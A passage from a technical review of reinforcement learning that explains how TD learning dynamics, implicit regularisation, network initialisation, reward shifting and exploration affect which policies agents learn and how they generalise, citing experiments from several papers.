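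TD learning does little to correct the level because an error in the level contributes little to the TD errors that drive the updates. At the start, both estimates are zero, so the TD errors equal the rewards, 1 and 0. Each TD error is the sum of a common part of 0.5, which comes from a level that is wrong by 50, and a part of plus or minus 0.5, which comes from state values that are wrong by 0.5 relative to that level. In general, an error along a pattern contributes to the TD error in proportion to $1-\gamma\lambda$.

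This order doesn't necessarily hurt an agent that stores its values in a table, since adding a constant to the values of all actions doesn't change which action is best. The formula also assumes real eigenvalues, which rules out, for example, a policy that always cycles through the same three or more states.

Sampling also adds noise to the updates. In the two-state example, an agent in A with correct values sees an error of +0.495 if it stays in A and −0.495 if it moves to B. These errors average to zero but don't shrink, so with a constant learning rate the estimates keep moving. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Bordelon, Masset and colleagues, 2023) derives learning curves for TD learning with fixed features and shows that this noise makes the value error level off above zero. The plateau depends on the learning rate, the discount factor and the batch size,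 and lowering the learning rate during training reduces it. With $\gamma=0$ the problem becomes supervised learning of the reward, and the plateau vanishes if the features can represent the rewards exactly.

### What early targets do to a network

Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so they can extend a smooth value function to states they have not seen. TD learning recovers the smooth part of the value function last. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network's early training targets therefore contain little it could generalise from.

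They illustrated this with kernel regression, in which a fixed function, the kernel, determines how much an update at one state changes the estimate at another. The states formed a random graph, and the kernel used the 20 smoothest eigenvectors. Training on more states improved predictions for the rest when the regression targets were the true values, but not when the targets contained only the 20 least smooth components.

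Generalising widely can also make TD learning unstable, because its targets move as its own estimates change. In another of their examples, the agent moves round a circle of 50 states and updates its estimates in only 40 of them. With $\gamma=0.99$, TD learning diverged with a kernel that spread updates widely, although Monte Carlo learning with the same kernel was stable. With a kernel that spread them very little, TD learning was stable but predicted zero in the ten states without updates.

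The argument is less complete for networks whose features change. Lyle and colleagues calculated the leading effect of finite step size, which includes a penalty on large gradients of the TD error and a term that aligns the gradients of successive states. They acknowledge that these terms do not obviously push a network to treat states separately. Their explanation is that early targets are jagged, and a network can fit jagged targets stably only if an update at one state has little effect on the others. This mechanism is plausible, but they did not prove a theorem about the features a network ends up with.

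Their experiments measured how far an update on one transition spreads to predictions at other states. For each transition in a sample, they separately applied one optimiser step and recorded how it changed the predictions at all the sampled states. The "update rank" is the number of singular values of the resulting matrix that exceed a tenth of the largest one. This is roughly the number of independent ways the updates change the predictions. A lookup table has full rank, since each update changes only one entry, and a network with a single weight has rank one.

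On Atari games with frequent rewards, deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn $Q$ by TD learning, ended with a higher update rank than randomly initialised networks. Networks trained without any rewards kept a low rank, as the theory predicts. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the researchers compared two actor-critic agents: PPO, whose policy and value estimate share a network, and DAAC, which gives each its own. Keeping the value gradients out of the policy network lowered the policy's update rank early in training in several games. DAAC's separate value network had the highest rank early on, although the policy networks sometimes overtook it later. Comparing the two agents' policies is more informative than comparing either policy with the value network, because ranks computed from values and from action probabilities measure slightly different things.

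The researchers then trained a fresh network to imitate a finished PPO agent in situations the agent had visited. On new levels, the copy did at least about as well as the original, and in five games, including *bigfish* and *climber*, it did clearly better. On Atari, copies of DQN agents changed their actions less often than the originals when noise was added to the screen. The path of training therefore affected how the agents generalised, since if only the final policy mattered, the copies should have generalised no better than the originals. The experiment does not isolate TD learning as the cause, because the copy also had the advantage of fixed targets, while the original's targets and data kept changing.

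### The regulariser in noisy TD learning

The eigenvector analysis describes the path of training. Kumar and colleagues instead asked which solutions a value network can settle on after it fits its data perfectly. Their theorem assumes many more weights than data points, so perfect solutions form a continuous family. Random noise in the updates moves the weights. Moving away from the family creates an error that pulls the weights back, but moving along it creates no error, so the effect of the noise can build up in that direction. The weights settle only where this effect cancels out.

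In supervised learning, earlier work had shown that this happens at stationary points of a function that measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Kumar and colleagues derived the corresponding function for TD learning. If the accumulated noise is equally strong in all directions, it is, up to a constant factor,

$$R_{\mathrm{TD}}(\theta)=\sum_i\Big(\big\|\nabla Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big\|^2-\gamma\,\nabla Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)^{\top}\,\overline{\nabla Q_\theta(s'_i,a'_i)}\Big)$$

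The sum runs over the recorded transitions, and the bar marks a gradient treated as a constant when differentiating $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$. The first term is the supervised regulariser, which favours solutions whose outputs change little when the weights change. The second term exists only in TD learning. Because of its minus sign, it favours solutions in which the gradient for a situation-action pair has a large dot product with the gradient for the pair that supplies its target.

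For the network's last layer, these gradients are the features $\phi(s,a)$ themselves. The regulariser therefore favours a large dot product between the features of successive pairs, which Kumar and colleagues call feature co-adaptation. The dot product can grow because the features point in more similar directions or because they get longer.

Whether the second term dominates depends on which actions appear in the targets. Suppose the recorded mouse went up and then left. Offline SARSA computes the target for "up" from the recorded next action, "left". Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimate, which might be "up" again even if no recorded mouse went up from that cell. If every pair in a target is also in the data, the first term penalises the squared length of every gradient that appears in the second. When the two sets of pairs match one to one, $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ is at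 least $1-\gamma$ times the supervised regulariser, so lowering it far enough requires smaller gradients. If a target uses an action missing from the data, the first term doesn't penalise the gradient for that pair, and the dot product can grow much more easily.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments on recorded Atari play fit this prediction. The dot products levelled off with offline SARSA, as they did with regression on returns, but kept rising with Q-learning and with a TD method that drew the next action from the policy that had produced the data. SARSA also trains on its own estimates, so using such targets is not enough to cause co-adaptation. The TD method's next actions were typical of that policy and just happened to be missing from the data, whereas earlier explanations of failure in training on recorded data had blamed actions that the policy would hardly ever take.

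A second experiment started from a value network that already played well and had small dot products. With further training, the dot products rose and the scores fell immediately, although the training error stayed small. This happened with both DQN and CQL, a method that explicitly penalises inflated estimates. Good solutions that fitted the data were therefore not stable under further TD training.

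To counteract the second term, Kumar and colleagues added a multiple of $\sum_i\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top\phi(s'_i,a'_i)$ to the training loss. They called this penalty DR3 and combined it with CQL and with REM, which averages an ensemble of value estimates. The table gives normalised scores across 17 Atari games, averaged over training.

| Recorded data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
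| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The DR3 penalty also helped on simulated robot tasks. In a large maze, CQL scored 0.3 after three million updates without DR3 and 26.3 with it. DR3 usually kept the features from collapsing onto a few directions, although the penalty does not explicitly require this. Even with DR3, Atari scores fell somewhat from their peak as training went on.

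These gains show that reducing the dot products helps, but not that the assumed noise makes them large. The theorem depends on a model of SGD's noise, whose true form is unknown. The penalty uses the simplest model and only the last layer, though a version based on noisy labels worked about as well. The analysis also covers only fixed datasets. It leaves out that an agent collecting its own data can correct its estimates by trying the action they favour and adding it to the data.

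### Two perfect solutions, one of them unstable

Kumar and colleagues also proved that with fixed features, TD learning cannot converge if the dot products between successive features add up to at least $1/\gamma$ times the sum of the squared feature lengths. *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how a related instability can determine which policy the algorithm learns.

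Each state has one numerical feature, and $Q(s,a)$ is that feature times the action's weight $\theta_a$. The agent has recorded two transitions from a state with feature 0.1. The first action led to a state with feature 0.061 and the second to a state with feature 0.161. Both rewards were −0.1, and $\gamma=0.9$. Two settings of the weights $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ fit these transitions exactly. With $(-2.22,-4.22)$ the agent always prefers the first action, and with $(0.22,2.22)$ it always prefers the second.

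Near the second solution, raising $\theta_2$ by 1 raises the estimate for the second action by 0.1 but raises its target by 0.145. When $\theta_2$ is slightly above 2.22, the estimate is therefore below its target, and TD learning pushes $\theta_2$ up further. Below 2.22, it pushes $\theta_2$ down. Near the first solution, the target moves by only 0.055 when the estimate moves by 0.1, so errors in $\theta_1$ shrink.

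Yin and colleagues first trained the weights from $(-2,1)$ with the true gradient of the squared error, which also accounts for changes in the target, and reached the second solution. When they switched to the TD update, the weights moved away from that solution, the error rose to a peak as the preferred action changed, and training settled at the first solution. If TD learning starts at $(-2,3)$ instead, $\theta_2$ grows without limit.

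The instability is helpful in this case because it moves TD learning away from the second solution. That solution fits the two recorded transitions, but it assigns positive values, which are impossible in this environment because every reward is −0.1.

Yin and colleagues fully analyzed a model with two weights using the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of randomly disturbed points spreads and settles. The second solution is a minimum of the squared error but a saddle point in the landscape that describes TD learning. Their proof covers only this model. They saw the same kind of switch in a network with 100 hidden units and in a larger network trained on 44 transitions from a small grid, but these were single demonstrations with chosen settings and do not show how often the switch happens.

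### Useful features from inaccurate targets

A network can also learn something useful from unfinished estimates. Li, Zhang and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer, trained by ordinary SGD steps, in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (November 2026).

In their environments, an episode has $H$ stages, and each observation is a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Rewards and transitions depend on quadratic functions of the observation, which the network has to learn. The agent collects data by acting at random, takes one SGD step on each new batch, and then copies the updated network to compute the next targets, without waiting for the estimates to converge.

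The first theorems concern the step at which a stage first receives an informative target. Li and colleagues showed that this step aligns the hidden features with the quadratic part of the target. They also showed that updating both the hidden weights and the output layer makes the response to the quadratic signal $2(d+1)$ times as large as training the output layer alone, or 22 times for $d=10$.

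The main theorem covers a narrower family with two actions, in which only the last stage gives a reward. Under random play, both actions in every earlier stage have the same expected return, so estimating the value of random play would not help the agent choose between them. But the target uses the larger of the two estimates at the next stage. If these estimates are $c+\beta g$ and $c-\beta g$, where $g$ is the quadratic feature, the larger one is $c+\beta|g|$. Because $g$ takes larger positive values than negative ones, the target tends to be higher where $g$ is high. An action that leads to such observations therefore gets a higher target, even if the estimated $\beta$ is far too small. Useful information moves back one stage per update while the estimates for later stages are still improving.

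After $K$ updates, the error in the estimates is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda_2K}{16H}\Big)+\text{errors from sampling and finite width}$$

once a constant that doesn't affect the choice of action is removed from each stage. Here $\lambda_2$ measures how fast the network picks up quadratic signals and shrinks no faster than about $1/d$, so the first term becomes small after a multiple of $Hd$ updates. The total regret over $T$ episodes then grows like $d^3H^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithms.

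The guarantee is weaker for early stages than the bound suggests. With $d=4$ and the smallest allowed number of quadratic features, the optimal values of the two actions differ by at most 0.125 in the last stage. One stage earlier, the largest difference is at least 96 times smaller, and it shrinks by the same factor with each stage before that. With an error of 0.001, it could therefore be impossible to tell which action is better in any stage but the last. The regret stays low anyway, because choosing the worse action in those stages loses almost no reward.

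Each stage also has its own network. Updating one stage doesn't change the weights that produce its target, so the gradients of successive estimates share no weights and their dot product is zero. The second term of Kumar and colleagues' regulariser is therefore also zero, so their result doesn't conflict with this one. With random exploration, the learner's policy doesn't affect its training data. Li and colleagues therefore proved that TD learning can find predictive features from poor targets when two usual sources of trouble, shared weights and policy-dependent data, are absent. They did not address which of several equally accurate networks it finds.

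### Linear control: the states an early policy drifts through

For policy gradient with shared weights, Razin and colleagues obtained exact answers about behaviour in new situations. They studied the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control:

$$x_h=Ax_{h-1}+Bu_{h-1},\qquad u_h=Kx_h,\qquad \text{cost}=\sum_{h=0}^{H}\|x_h\|^2$$

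The state $x$ has $D$ coordinates, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the system. Training adjusts the controller $K$, which starts at zero, to bring the state to zero. The controls can move the state in any direction and using them carries no penalty, so the best controller does this in one step. A controller is optimal in training if $(A+BK)x_0=0$ for every initial state $x_0$ used in training. If these initial states do not span the whole space, infinitely many controllers satisfy this condition, and they can behave arbitrarily from initial states outside that span.

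The gradient depends on every state the system visits, including those it reaches only because the controller is still poor. An update tends to improve the controller's response to each of these states. The final controller's performance from new initial states therefore depends on the states the system visits early in training.

When $A$ and $B$ are both the identity matrix, an uncontrolled state stays where it is, and a controlled state moves only within the span of the initial states used in training. The gradient is zero in all directions orthogonal to that span, so $K$ remains zero there. The trained controller is therefore perfect from the training initial states but does nothing from an initial state orthogonal to them.

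At the other extreme, $A$ shifts the state from one coordinate to the next, and from the last back to the first. Training uses a single start, on the first coordinate. With $K=0$, the system visits every coordinate in turn, so the first gradient contains information about all of them. For a suitable learning rate, a single update gives the final controller. The fraction of the ideal control that it applies on coordinate $d$ is

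$$1-\frac{2(d-1)}{H+D}$$

With five coordinates and a horizon of five steps, this fraction is 100% on the first coordinate and 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on the others. Coordinates visited earlier get a larger correction because they affect more of the later costs. After the update, the controller sends the training start straight to zero, the system no longer visits the other coordinates, and learning stops. With a horizon of 45 steps, the fractions on the last four coordinates rise to between 84% and 96%, and they approach 100% as the horizon grows.

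This example also shows why policy gradient does not find the controller with the smallest norm, which acts only on the first coordinate and has a squared norm of 1. With five coordinates and five steps, the learned controller has a squared norm of 2.2, and the extra 1.2 comes entirely from how it acts on coordinates where training never started.

Most systems lie between these extremes. For a random matrix $A$, Razin and colleagues proved that the first update already improves the response to unseen starts on average. The guaranteed relative improvement is tiny, at most about $1.5\times10^{-11}$ for five coordinates and five steps at the learning rates the theorem allows. Experiments give a better sense of the effect's practical size. With the same dimensions and 20 runs per system, the identity system did not extrapolate, while the shift system and random systems extrapolated substantially.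 Random systems often extrapolated less than the shift system, which the theory does not explain.

Razin and colleagues then trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum upright and to hold a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, at a target position. An untrained network applies almost no control, so both objects at first fall through positions below their starting points. After training, the networks also succeeded almost perfectly from unseen starts below the training starts. For the quadcopter, success varied with the distance from the training starts, and the networks also had some success from starts displaced sideways.

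The researchers also changed the training objective to produce networks that did well from the starting states used in training but steered the system to the wrong place from others. The training states and architecture therefore did not rule out such networks, but ordinary policy gradient avoided them. In these experiments, the state drifted without deliberate exploration by the agent, and the researchers computed gradients by differentiating through a known simulator. They left open whether the results hold when an agent must estimate gradients from sampled episodes.

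## Experiments on the starting weights of agents trained from scratch

In Razin and colleagues' control problems, the controller took no action before training, and the states the system drifted through shaped what the controller learned. An untrained neural network usually does act, so its random starting weights determine where the agent goes first and which data it learns from.

Suppose an untrained network gives "right" a score of 5 in most cells of the mouse's grid and gives the other three moves a score of 0. The softmax gives "right" a probability of 98% in those cells, so the mouse spends its first episodes along the right-hand wall, far from the cheese in the top-left corner. If the network's last layer has no biases, dividing its weights by 100 turns the scores into 0.05 and 0. The probability of "right" falls to 26%, and the mouse moves almost at random. The two networks can represent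 the same policies, and both train on the same reward.

### Straight paths from untrained networks

A random network tends to favour similar actions in neighbouring states. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, analysed this for policies that output a continuous action, such as a push in some direction. The simplest case is a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Without biases, Adamczyk's formula implies that the actions in two states whose vectors lie at an angle $\theta$ have the correlation

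$$\rho(\theta)=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

The correlation is 0.99 at 10 degrees, 0.88 at 30 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees. It reaches zero only when the states point in opposite directions.

Similar actions in neighbouring states produce nearly straight paths. Suppose each action is added to the agent's position, and the first action is $c$. Then the position after $t$ steps differs from $s_0+ct$ by at most $\tfrac12\delta L t^2$, where $\delta$ is the longest possible step and $L$ limits how much the action can change per unit of distance. With $c=\delta=0.1$ and $L=0.1$, the agent has moved 0.5 after five steps, give or take 0.125. After 20 steps the possible error is as large as the predicted distance, so the path may have turned. Adamczyk states the result for a wider class of environments, but the proof works only if repeating an action moves the agent by the same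 amount each time.

Adamczyk calls such paths ballistic. If every episode starts from the same state, an agent with a deterministic network and no added noise repeats the same path, so the first data cover very little of the environment.

Redrawing all the weights at every step produces a random walk instead. For ReLU networks, the steps get larger further from the origin. Adamczyk derives a long-run density that falls with distance $r$ like $1/r^d$ in $d$ dimensions. This density falls too slowly to have a finite integral, so it cannot be a true equilibrium, but it indicates that the agent often reaches distant regions.

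Adamczyk also simulated agents that had to pass through a narrow gap in a wall. Agents with a fixed network often missed the gap, and those whose network was constantly redrawn got through only slowly. Agents that kept one network for the first steps and then switched to redrawing explored more effectively. Ordinary training keeps one network for a whole episode, so the fixed-network case is closer to practice. The simulations involved no training, so they show the data an agent would first collect but not what it would learn from that data.

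### Starts that earn no reward

The first data can also contain nothing to learn from. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained an agent to bid in five successive auctions against a competitor who always bids 5. The agent wins an auction by bidding more than 5, pays what it bid, and receives the value of its wins after the last auction. If it always bids less than 5, it earns exactly zero, and REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient update, leaves its weights unchanged.

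The researchers compared three ways of starting the policy network. The first used Glorot (Xavier) initialization, a common random scheme, with zero biases in the output layer. The second kept these weights but set the output bias to favour bids around 10. The third also set the last layer's weights to zero, so that in every state the bids started with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the outcomes of 27 runs for each start, covering three algorithms, three learning rates and three random seeds. A run counted as collapsed if its reward reached at least 5 but averaged less than 1 over the last 100 rounds of training. A high final reward means an average of at least 5 out of a possible 25.

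| Starting weights | Zero reward throughout | Collapse after reward | Low reward or numerical failure | High final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glorot | 23 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Glorot, bids around 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Zero last layer, bids around 10 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 3 |

The output units in these networks were ReLUs, which helps to explain the first row. If the unit that sets the mean bid has a negative input, the mean is zero. If the unit that sets the standard deviation also has a negative input, the standard deviation is at its minimum of 0.1, and a winning bid is 50 standard deviations from the mean.

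The 27 runs share three seeds, so they are not independent tests. All nine zero-reward runs in the second row came from the same seed, which failed with every algorithm and learning rate. The third start always gave the agent some reward to learn from at first, but most of those runs later collapsed. When Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald limited the size of each update, all 18 REINFORCE runs from this start kept a high reward. The start therefore gave the agent useful data, but whether the agent kept getting such data depended on the updates.

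### The size of the last layer

The best-known advice on starting weights comes from *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), which trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots and varied more than 50 design choices. Many choices interact, so varying one at a time could give misleading results, but varying all of them at random would have produced hardly any agents that learned. The researchers therefore randomly varied one group of related choices at a time and kept the others close to the settings of a standard PPO implementation.

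For network architecture, they drew 4,000 combinations of settings per robot and trained each with three seeds. The last policy layer's starting weights were either at their usual scale or 10, 100 or 1,000 times smaller. For each scale, they reported the score that only the best 5% of combinations exceeded, which is roughly what someone could expect to reach by trying 20 random combinations of the other settings.

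Shrinking the last policy layer raised this score by 66% on Humanoid, the robot with a human-like body. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommended making that layer's weights 100 times smaller and using a low initial standard deviation for the actions. With actions scaled from −1 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 worked best on every robot except the one-legged Hopper. Similarly, *PolicyFlow* (2026) found that, on a simulated four-legged robot, Glorot weights with a zero output layer did better than Glorot weights or zeros in every layer.

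A smaller last layer replaces an untrained agent's random habit with undirected noise. Suppose the agent's position is the sum of its actions. In $t$ steps, random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves it about $\sigma\sqrt t$ from its start, while a constant mean action $c$ makes it drift $ct$. If $\sigma$ and $c$ are both 0.5, the drift dominates after the first step. If $c$ is 100 times smaller, the noise dominates for 10,000 steps, ten times the longest episode in these tasks. Robots' movements are not simple sums of their actions, but a smaller last layer has a similar effect on them.

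The 66% gain could come from faster learning alone, without better final policies, because the score averages the return over the whole of training. Training on Humanoid lasted two million steps, with an evaluation every 100,000. Suppose one agent jumps from zero to its final return at 400,000 steps and another jumps to the same return at 1.1 million. The first has 17 evaluations at that return and the second has 10, so the first scores 70% higher with an equally good final policy.

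The scale of the value network's last layer mattered much less. Andrychowicz and colleagues don't explain why, but it is probably because the value network doesn't choose the agent's actions. A badly scaled policy makes the agent collect poor data immediately, whereas a wrong value estimate only changes how strongly the agent reinforces actions it has already sampled, and training soon corrects the estimate using observed rewards. The standard settings also rescaled the value targets, so the value network did not have to produce large outputs.

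### Orthogonal and Kaiming weights

Andrychowicz and colleagues found little difference between random schemes for layers other than the last, except that Kaiming weights did worse. Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues looked at these schemes more closely in *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020). The LeCun scheme draws each weight independently, with a variance of one divided by the number of inputs. The Kaiming scheme doubles this variance to make up for the inputs that ReLU units set to zero. The orthogonal scheme makes the rows of a weight matrix perpendicular and equally long, so a square layer stretches every input direction by the same factor.

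Rao and colleagues first measured the actions of untrained policies in 5,000 random states, averaged over 100 sets of starting weights. Among policies with the same added noise, the mean action varied least from state to state when the policy had LeCun weights, and most when it had Xavier or Kaiming weights. A wide spread of actions adds variety only within the limits of the action range, because the environment clips any action beyond them to the nearest limit. TRPO started with a standard deviation equal to the action limit, so 32% of its actions would be clipped if the mean were zero, and 52% if the mean were at the limit.

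They then trained agents on six simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. TD3, which trains a deterministic policy to choose actions with high estimated $Q$, learned fastest and reached the highest final return with orthogonal weights. With Kaiming weights, it learned more slowly on the more complex tasks but reached almost as high a return. On the cart-pole tasks, in which a moving cart controls a pole, Kaiming weights led to a clearly lower average final return because some runs never learned anything.

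Experiments with SAC, a related method with a stochastic policy, give more direct evidence that the first actions matter. Agents that started with LeCun or orthogonal weights had almost identical initial action distributions and learning curves. Agents that started with Kaiming weights initially put more probability on extreme actions, learned more slowly and reached lower final performance.

The first batch of data explains only part of the difference. The TD3 paper suggested starting with uniformly random actions to remove the influence of the first policy. When Rao and colleagues collected 10,000 such steps, agents with LeCun weights improved but still did not match those with orthogonal weights. After these steps, the agent collects data with its own policy. The initialization scheme also affects how well gradients pass through the layers.

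Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024), in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, studied how orthogonal weights change during training. They measured the stable rank of each weight matrix, roughly the number of directions it uses. In networks with 64 units per layer, ordinary training quickly reduced the stable rank, often to less than 10. They then added the penalty $\lambda\|WW^\top-sI\|_F^2$, which keeps the rows of each weight matrix $W$ perpendicular, with squared length about $s$. This turned a property of the starting weights into an explicit regulariser, and agents learned sequences of tasks much better. But a low stable rank or large weights at the start did not necessarily prevent an agent from learning a task, so neither alone explains the failures.

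### Adding a constant to every reward

For methods that learn $Q$, a change in the reward can have exactly the same effect as a change in the starting estimates. Suppose an agent receives $r+c$ instead of $r$ at every step, and let $Q'$ be its estimates. Q-learning changes them in proportion to the error

$$r+c+\gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')-Q'(s,a)$$

Now write $Q'=\hat Q+\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$. The added constant contributes $\frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$ to the target and $\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$ to the old estimate, a difference of $-c$, which cancels the $c$ in the reward. The error becomes

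$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')-\hat Q(s,a)$$

This is the ordinary error for the original reward. The constant does not change which action has the highest estimate, so an agent that acts on these estimates also collects the same data. Adding $c$ to every reward is therefore equivalent to shifting the initial estimates by $-c/(1-\gamma)$. *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended this equivalence from tables to neural networks, where the shift acts like a fixed number added to the output.

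With $c=-0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the shift is $+10$. In a maze with a single reward of 1 at the goal, no true value exceeds 1, so a network whose outputs start near zero is equivalent to one whose initial estimates are ten times the best possible return everywhere. If the agent tries an action that brings no reward, the target is $0.99\times10=9.9$, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate falls from 10 to 9.99. Untried actions in the same state are still valued at 10, so the agent prefers one of them next time. An action that leads to a state with untried actions keeps a target of 9.9, which draws the agent towards unexplored parts of the maze. With $c=+0.1$, the initial estimates are equivalent to $-10$. Any action the agent has tried then looks better than the untried ones, so the agent tends to repeat actions it has already tried.

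In their own maze, Sun and colleagues found that Q-learning reached the goal sooner with a negative shift than with occasional random actions or a bonus for rarely visited states. They used positive shifts for training on recorded data, where the agent cannot test an optimistic guess. There, the shift can affect which policy the agent learns from the same data.

The equivalence holds only if the agent keeps receiving the constant forever. Suppose the mouse is one step from the cheese, and eating it ends the episode. With $c=+0.1$, eating the cheese earns 1.1, while avoiding it forever earns $0.1/0.01=10$, so avoiding it becomes the best policy. With $c=-0.1$, eating earns 0.9 and avoiding earns −10, so eating is still best. To preserve the equivalence, the agent must treat the end of an episode as worth $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of zero. In a network, optimism can also disappear too early, because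 lowering the estimates for visited states may also lower them for similar, unvisited states.

### Simple functions at the start

Random networks also differ in how sharply their outputs change with the input. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *SimBa* that networks that start out as smoother, simpler functions also learn simpler functions, and that this lets larger networks work well in reinforcement learning.

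They measured simplicity before training. Each network received the 90,000 points of a two-dimensional grid as inputs, and its outputs formed a greyscale image. A Fourier transform split the image into waves of different frequencies $k$ with amplitudes $\tilde f(k)$. The complexity of the function is its average frequency, weighted by amplitude:

$$c(f)=\frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

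A function $f$ with amplitude 3 at frequency 1 and amplitude 1 at frequency 5 has a complexity of $c(f)=(3+5)/4=2$. The simplicity score is the average of $1/c(f)$ over 100 sets of random weights.

The SimBa architecture modifies a standard network by rescaling each input with a running mean and variance, adding a direct path around each block of nonlinear units, and normalising the features before each block and before the output. On seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, adding the direct paths to a standard network raised SAC's average return by 50 points, layer normalisation raised it by 150, and the full architecture by 550. Standard networks did worse as they grew from 0.1 to 17 million weights, while SimBa networks improved. This gain came mainly from the value network. Widening its layers from 64 to 1,024 units raised the return from 347 to 674, while widening the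 policy network by the same amount lowered it to 193.

The evidence that simplicity caused these gains is weaker. Across twelve architectures of equal size, the correlation between simplicity score and return was 0.54, just below the roughly 0.58 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with twelve points. Eight of the twelve were also variants of the same design. Among architectures that all rescaled their inputs, the correlation was 0.79. Removing the input rescaling from SimBa raised the simplicity score but clearly lowered the return. Lee and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced test inputs fail to capture the benefit of rescaling.

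SimBa does not measure the simplicity of the trained functions. It relies on earlier studies in which simplicity at the start predicted simplicity after training, and argues that the changing data make a direct comparison difficult in reinforcement learning. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) gives a reason for caution by arguing, outside reinforcement learning, that the randomness and finite step size of training can erase structure inherited from the starting weights. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) gives another by questioning whether simplicity is always desirable, citing reinforcement learning studies in which networks designed to represent high frequencies seemed to suit the task better. SimBa's components clearly help agents learn, but its experiments do not establish that they help by making policies simpler.

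### Faster learning or a different solution

Most of these experiments cannot show which of several equally good policies an agent learns. Andrychowicz et al. scored the whole learning curve, and the maze experiment by Sun et al. measured how soon agents succeeded. Rao et al. and Lee et al. also compared returns late in training, but not the policies that produced them.

In some cases, the starting parameters clearly affect how fast an agent learns but not whether it eventually succeeds. *Trainability-Simulability Tradeoff in Parameterized IQP-based Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) tested policies that combine a neural network with a quantum circuit. Changing only the circuit's starting angles lowered the area under the learning curve by 0.17, but all 20 runs still reached the success criterion.

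The starting weights can also change which runs succeed. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to play the video game Pong from fixed, random image features. Kaiming weights in the last policy layer gave actions initial scores with magnitudes of 28 to 55, compared with 0.4 to 1.4 for small orthogonal weights. A gap of 28 between two scores makes one action more than a trillion times as likely as the other, and the Kaiming policies soon lost almost all their randomness. Even so, 4 of 16 agents learned with Kaiming weights and 4 of 15 with small orthogonal weights.

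No seed succeeded with both starts, so the fixed features did not determine success on their own. But there is little evidence that one start favours the seeds that fail with the other, because if success under the two starts were independent, there would be no overlap about 24% of the time. In both conditions, the successful agents relied on only one or two neurons, so their solutions were alike in at least that respect.

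*EASE-KV* (2026), which trained a policy to adjust a memory allocation, gives the clearest sign that different starting weights can lead to different solutions. After a "warm-neutral" start, the trained policy left the allocation unchanged in 85% of cases and reached 75.5% accuracy on the test questions. Trained from scratch, it chose an adjustment of −4 in 81% of cases and reached 73.5%. The two policies usually made different choices, although their accuracies differed by two percentage points. This may be partly because the actions earned nearly the same reward; a fixed rule with no learned policy reached 75.0%. The softmax theorems also predict that an initial preference can survive training when rewards are nearly tied.

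## Tests outside the training environment: exploration and learned goals

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a mouse that heads for the corner earns the same reward as one that heads for the cheese. Testing with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish the two policies, because they then earn different rewards.

A low score in a new situation can have other causes, though. The agent may have no experience of the states it now faces, or the change may disrupt its behaviour altogether. Lack of experience can result from how the agent explored.

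### Exploring more than the training task requires

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect in a 5-by-5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach an adjacent corner. The step that reaches the goal gives a reward of 2 and every other step gives −0.04, so the best route takes four steps and earns 1.88. At test time, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, where the best route takes eight steps and earns 1.72. The agent stores its values in a table, so it cannot guess what to do in a cell it has never visited.

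The researchers compared two exploration rules for Q-learning. The $\varepsilon$-greedy rule takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. The UCB rule always takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. After 1,000 steps, the bonus is $0.26c$ for an action tried 100 times and $2.63c$ for an action tried once.

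Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, both rules quickly reached the best training return. From the new starting corner, the UCB agents reliably took the best route, while the $\varepsilon$-greedy agents did worse and varied widely, even though Jiang and colleagues had chosen the setting for each rule that did best on the test. An agent that has learned the short route and acts at random one time in ten will walk straight from its usual start to the test corner only about once in 2.5 million attempts. The UCB agent keeps returning to and learning from cells that are useless for the training task, much as the drifting controllers in the linear control problems learned from states that a good controller never visits.

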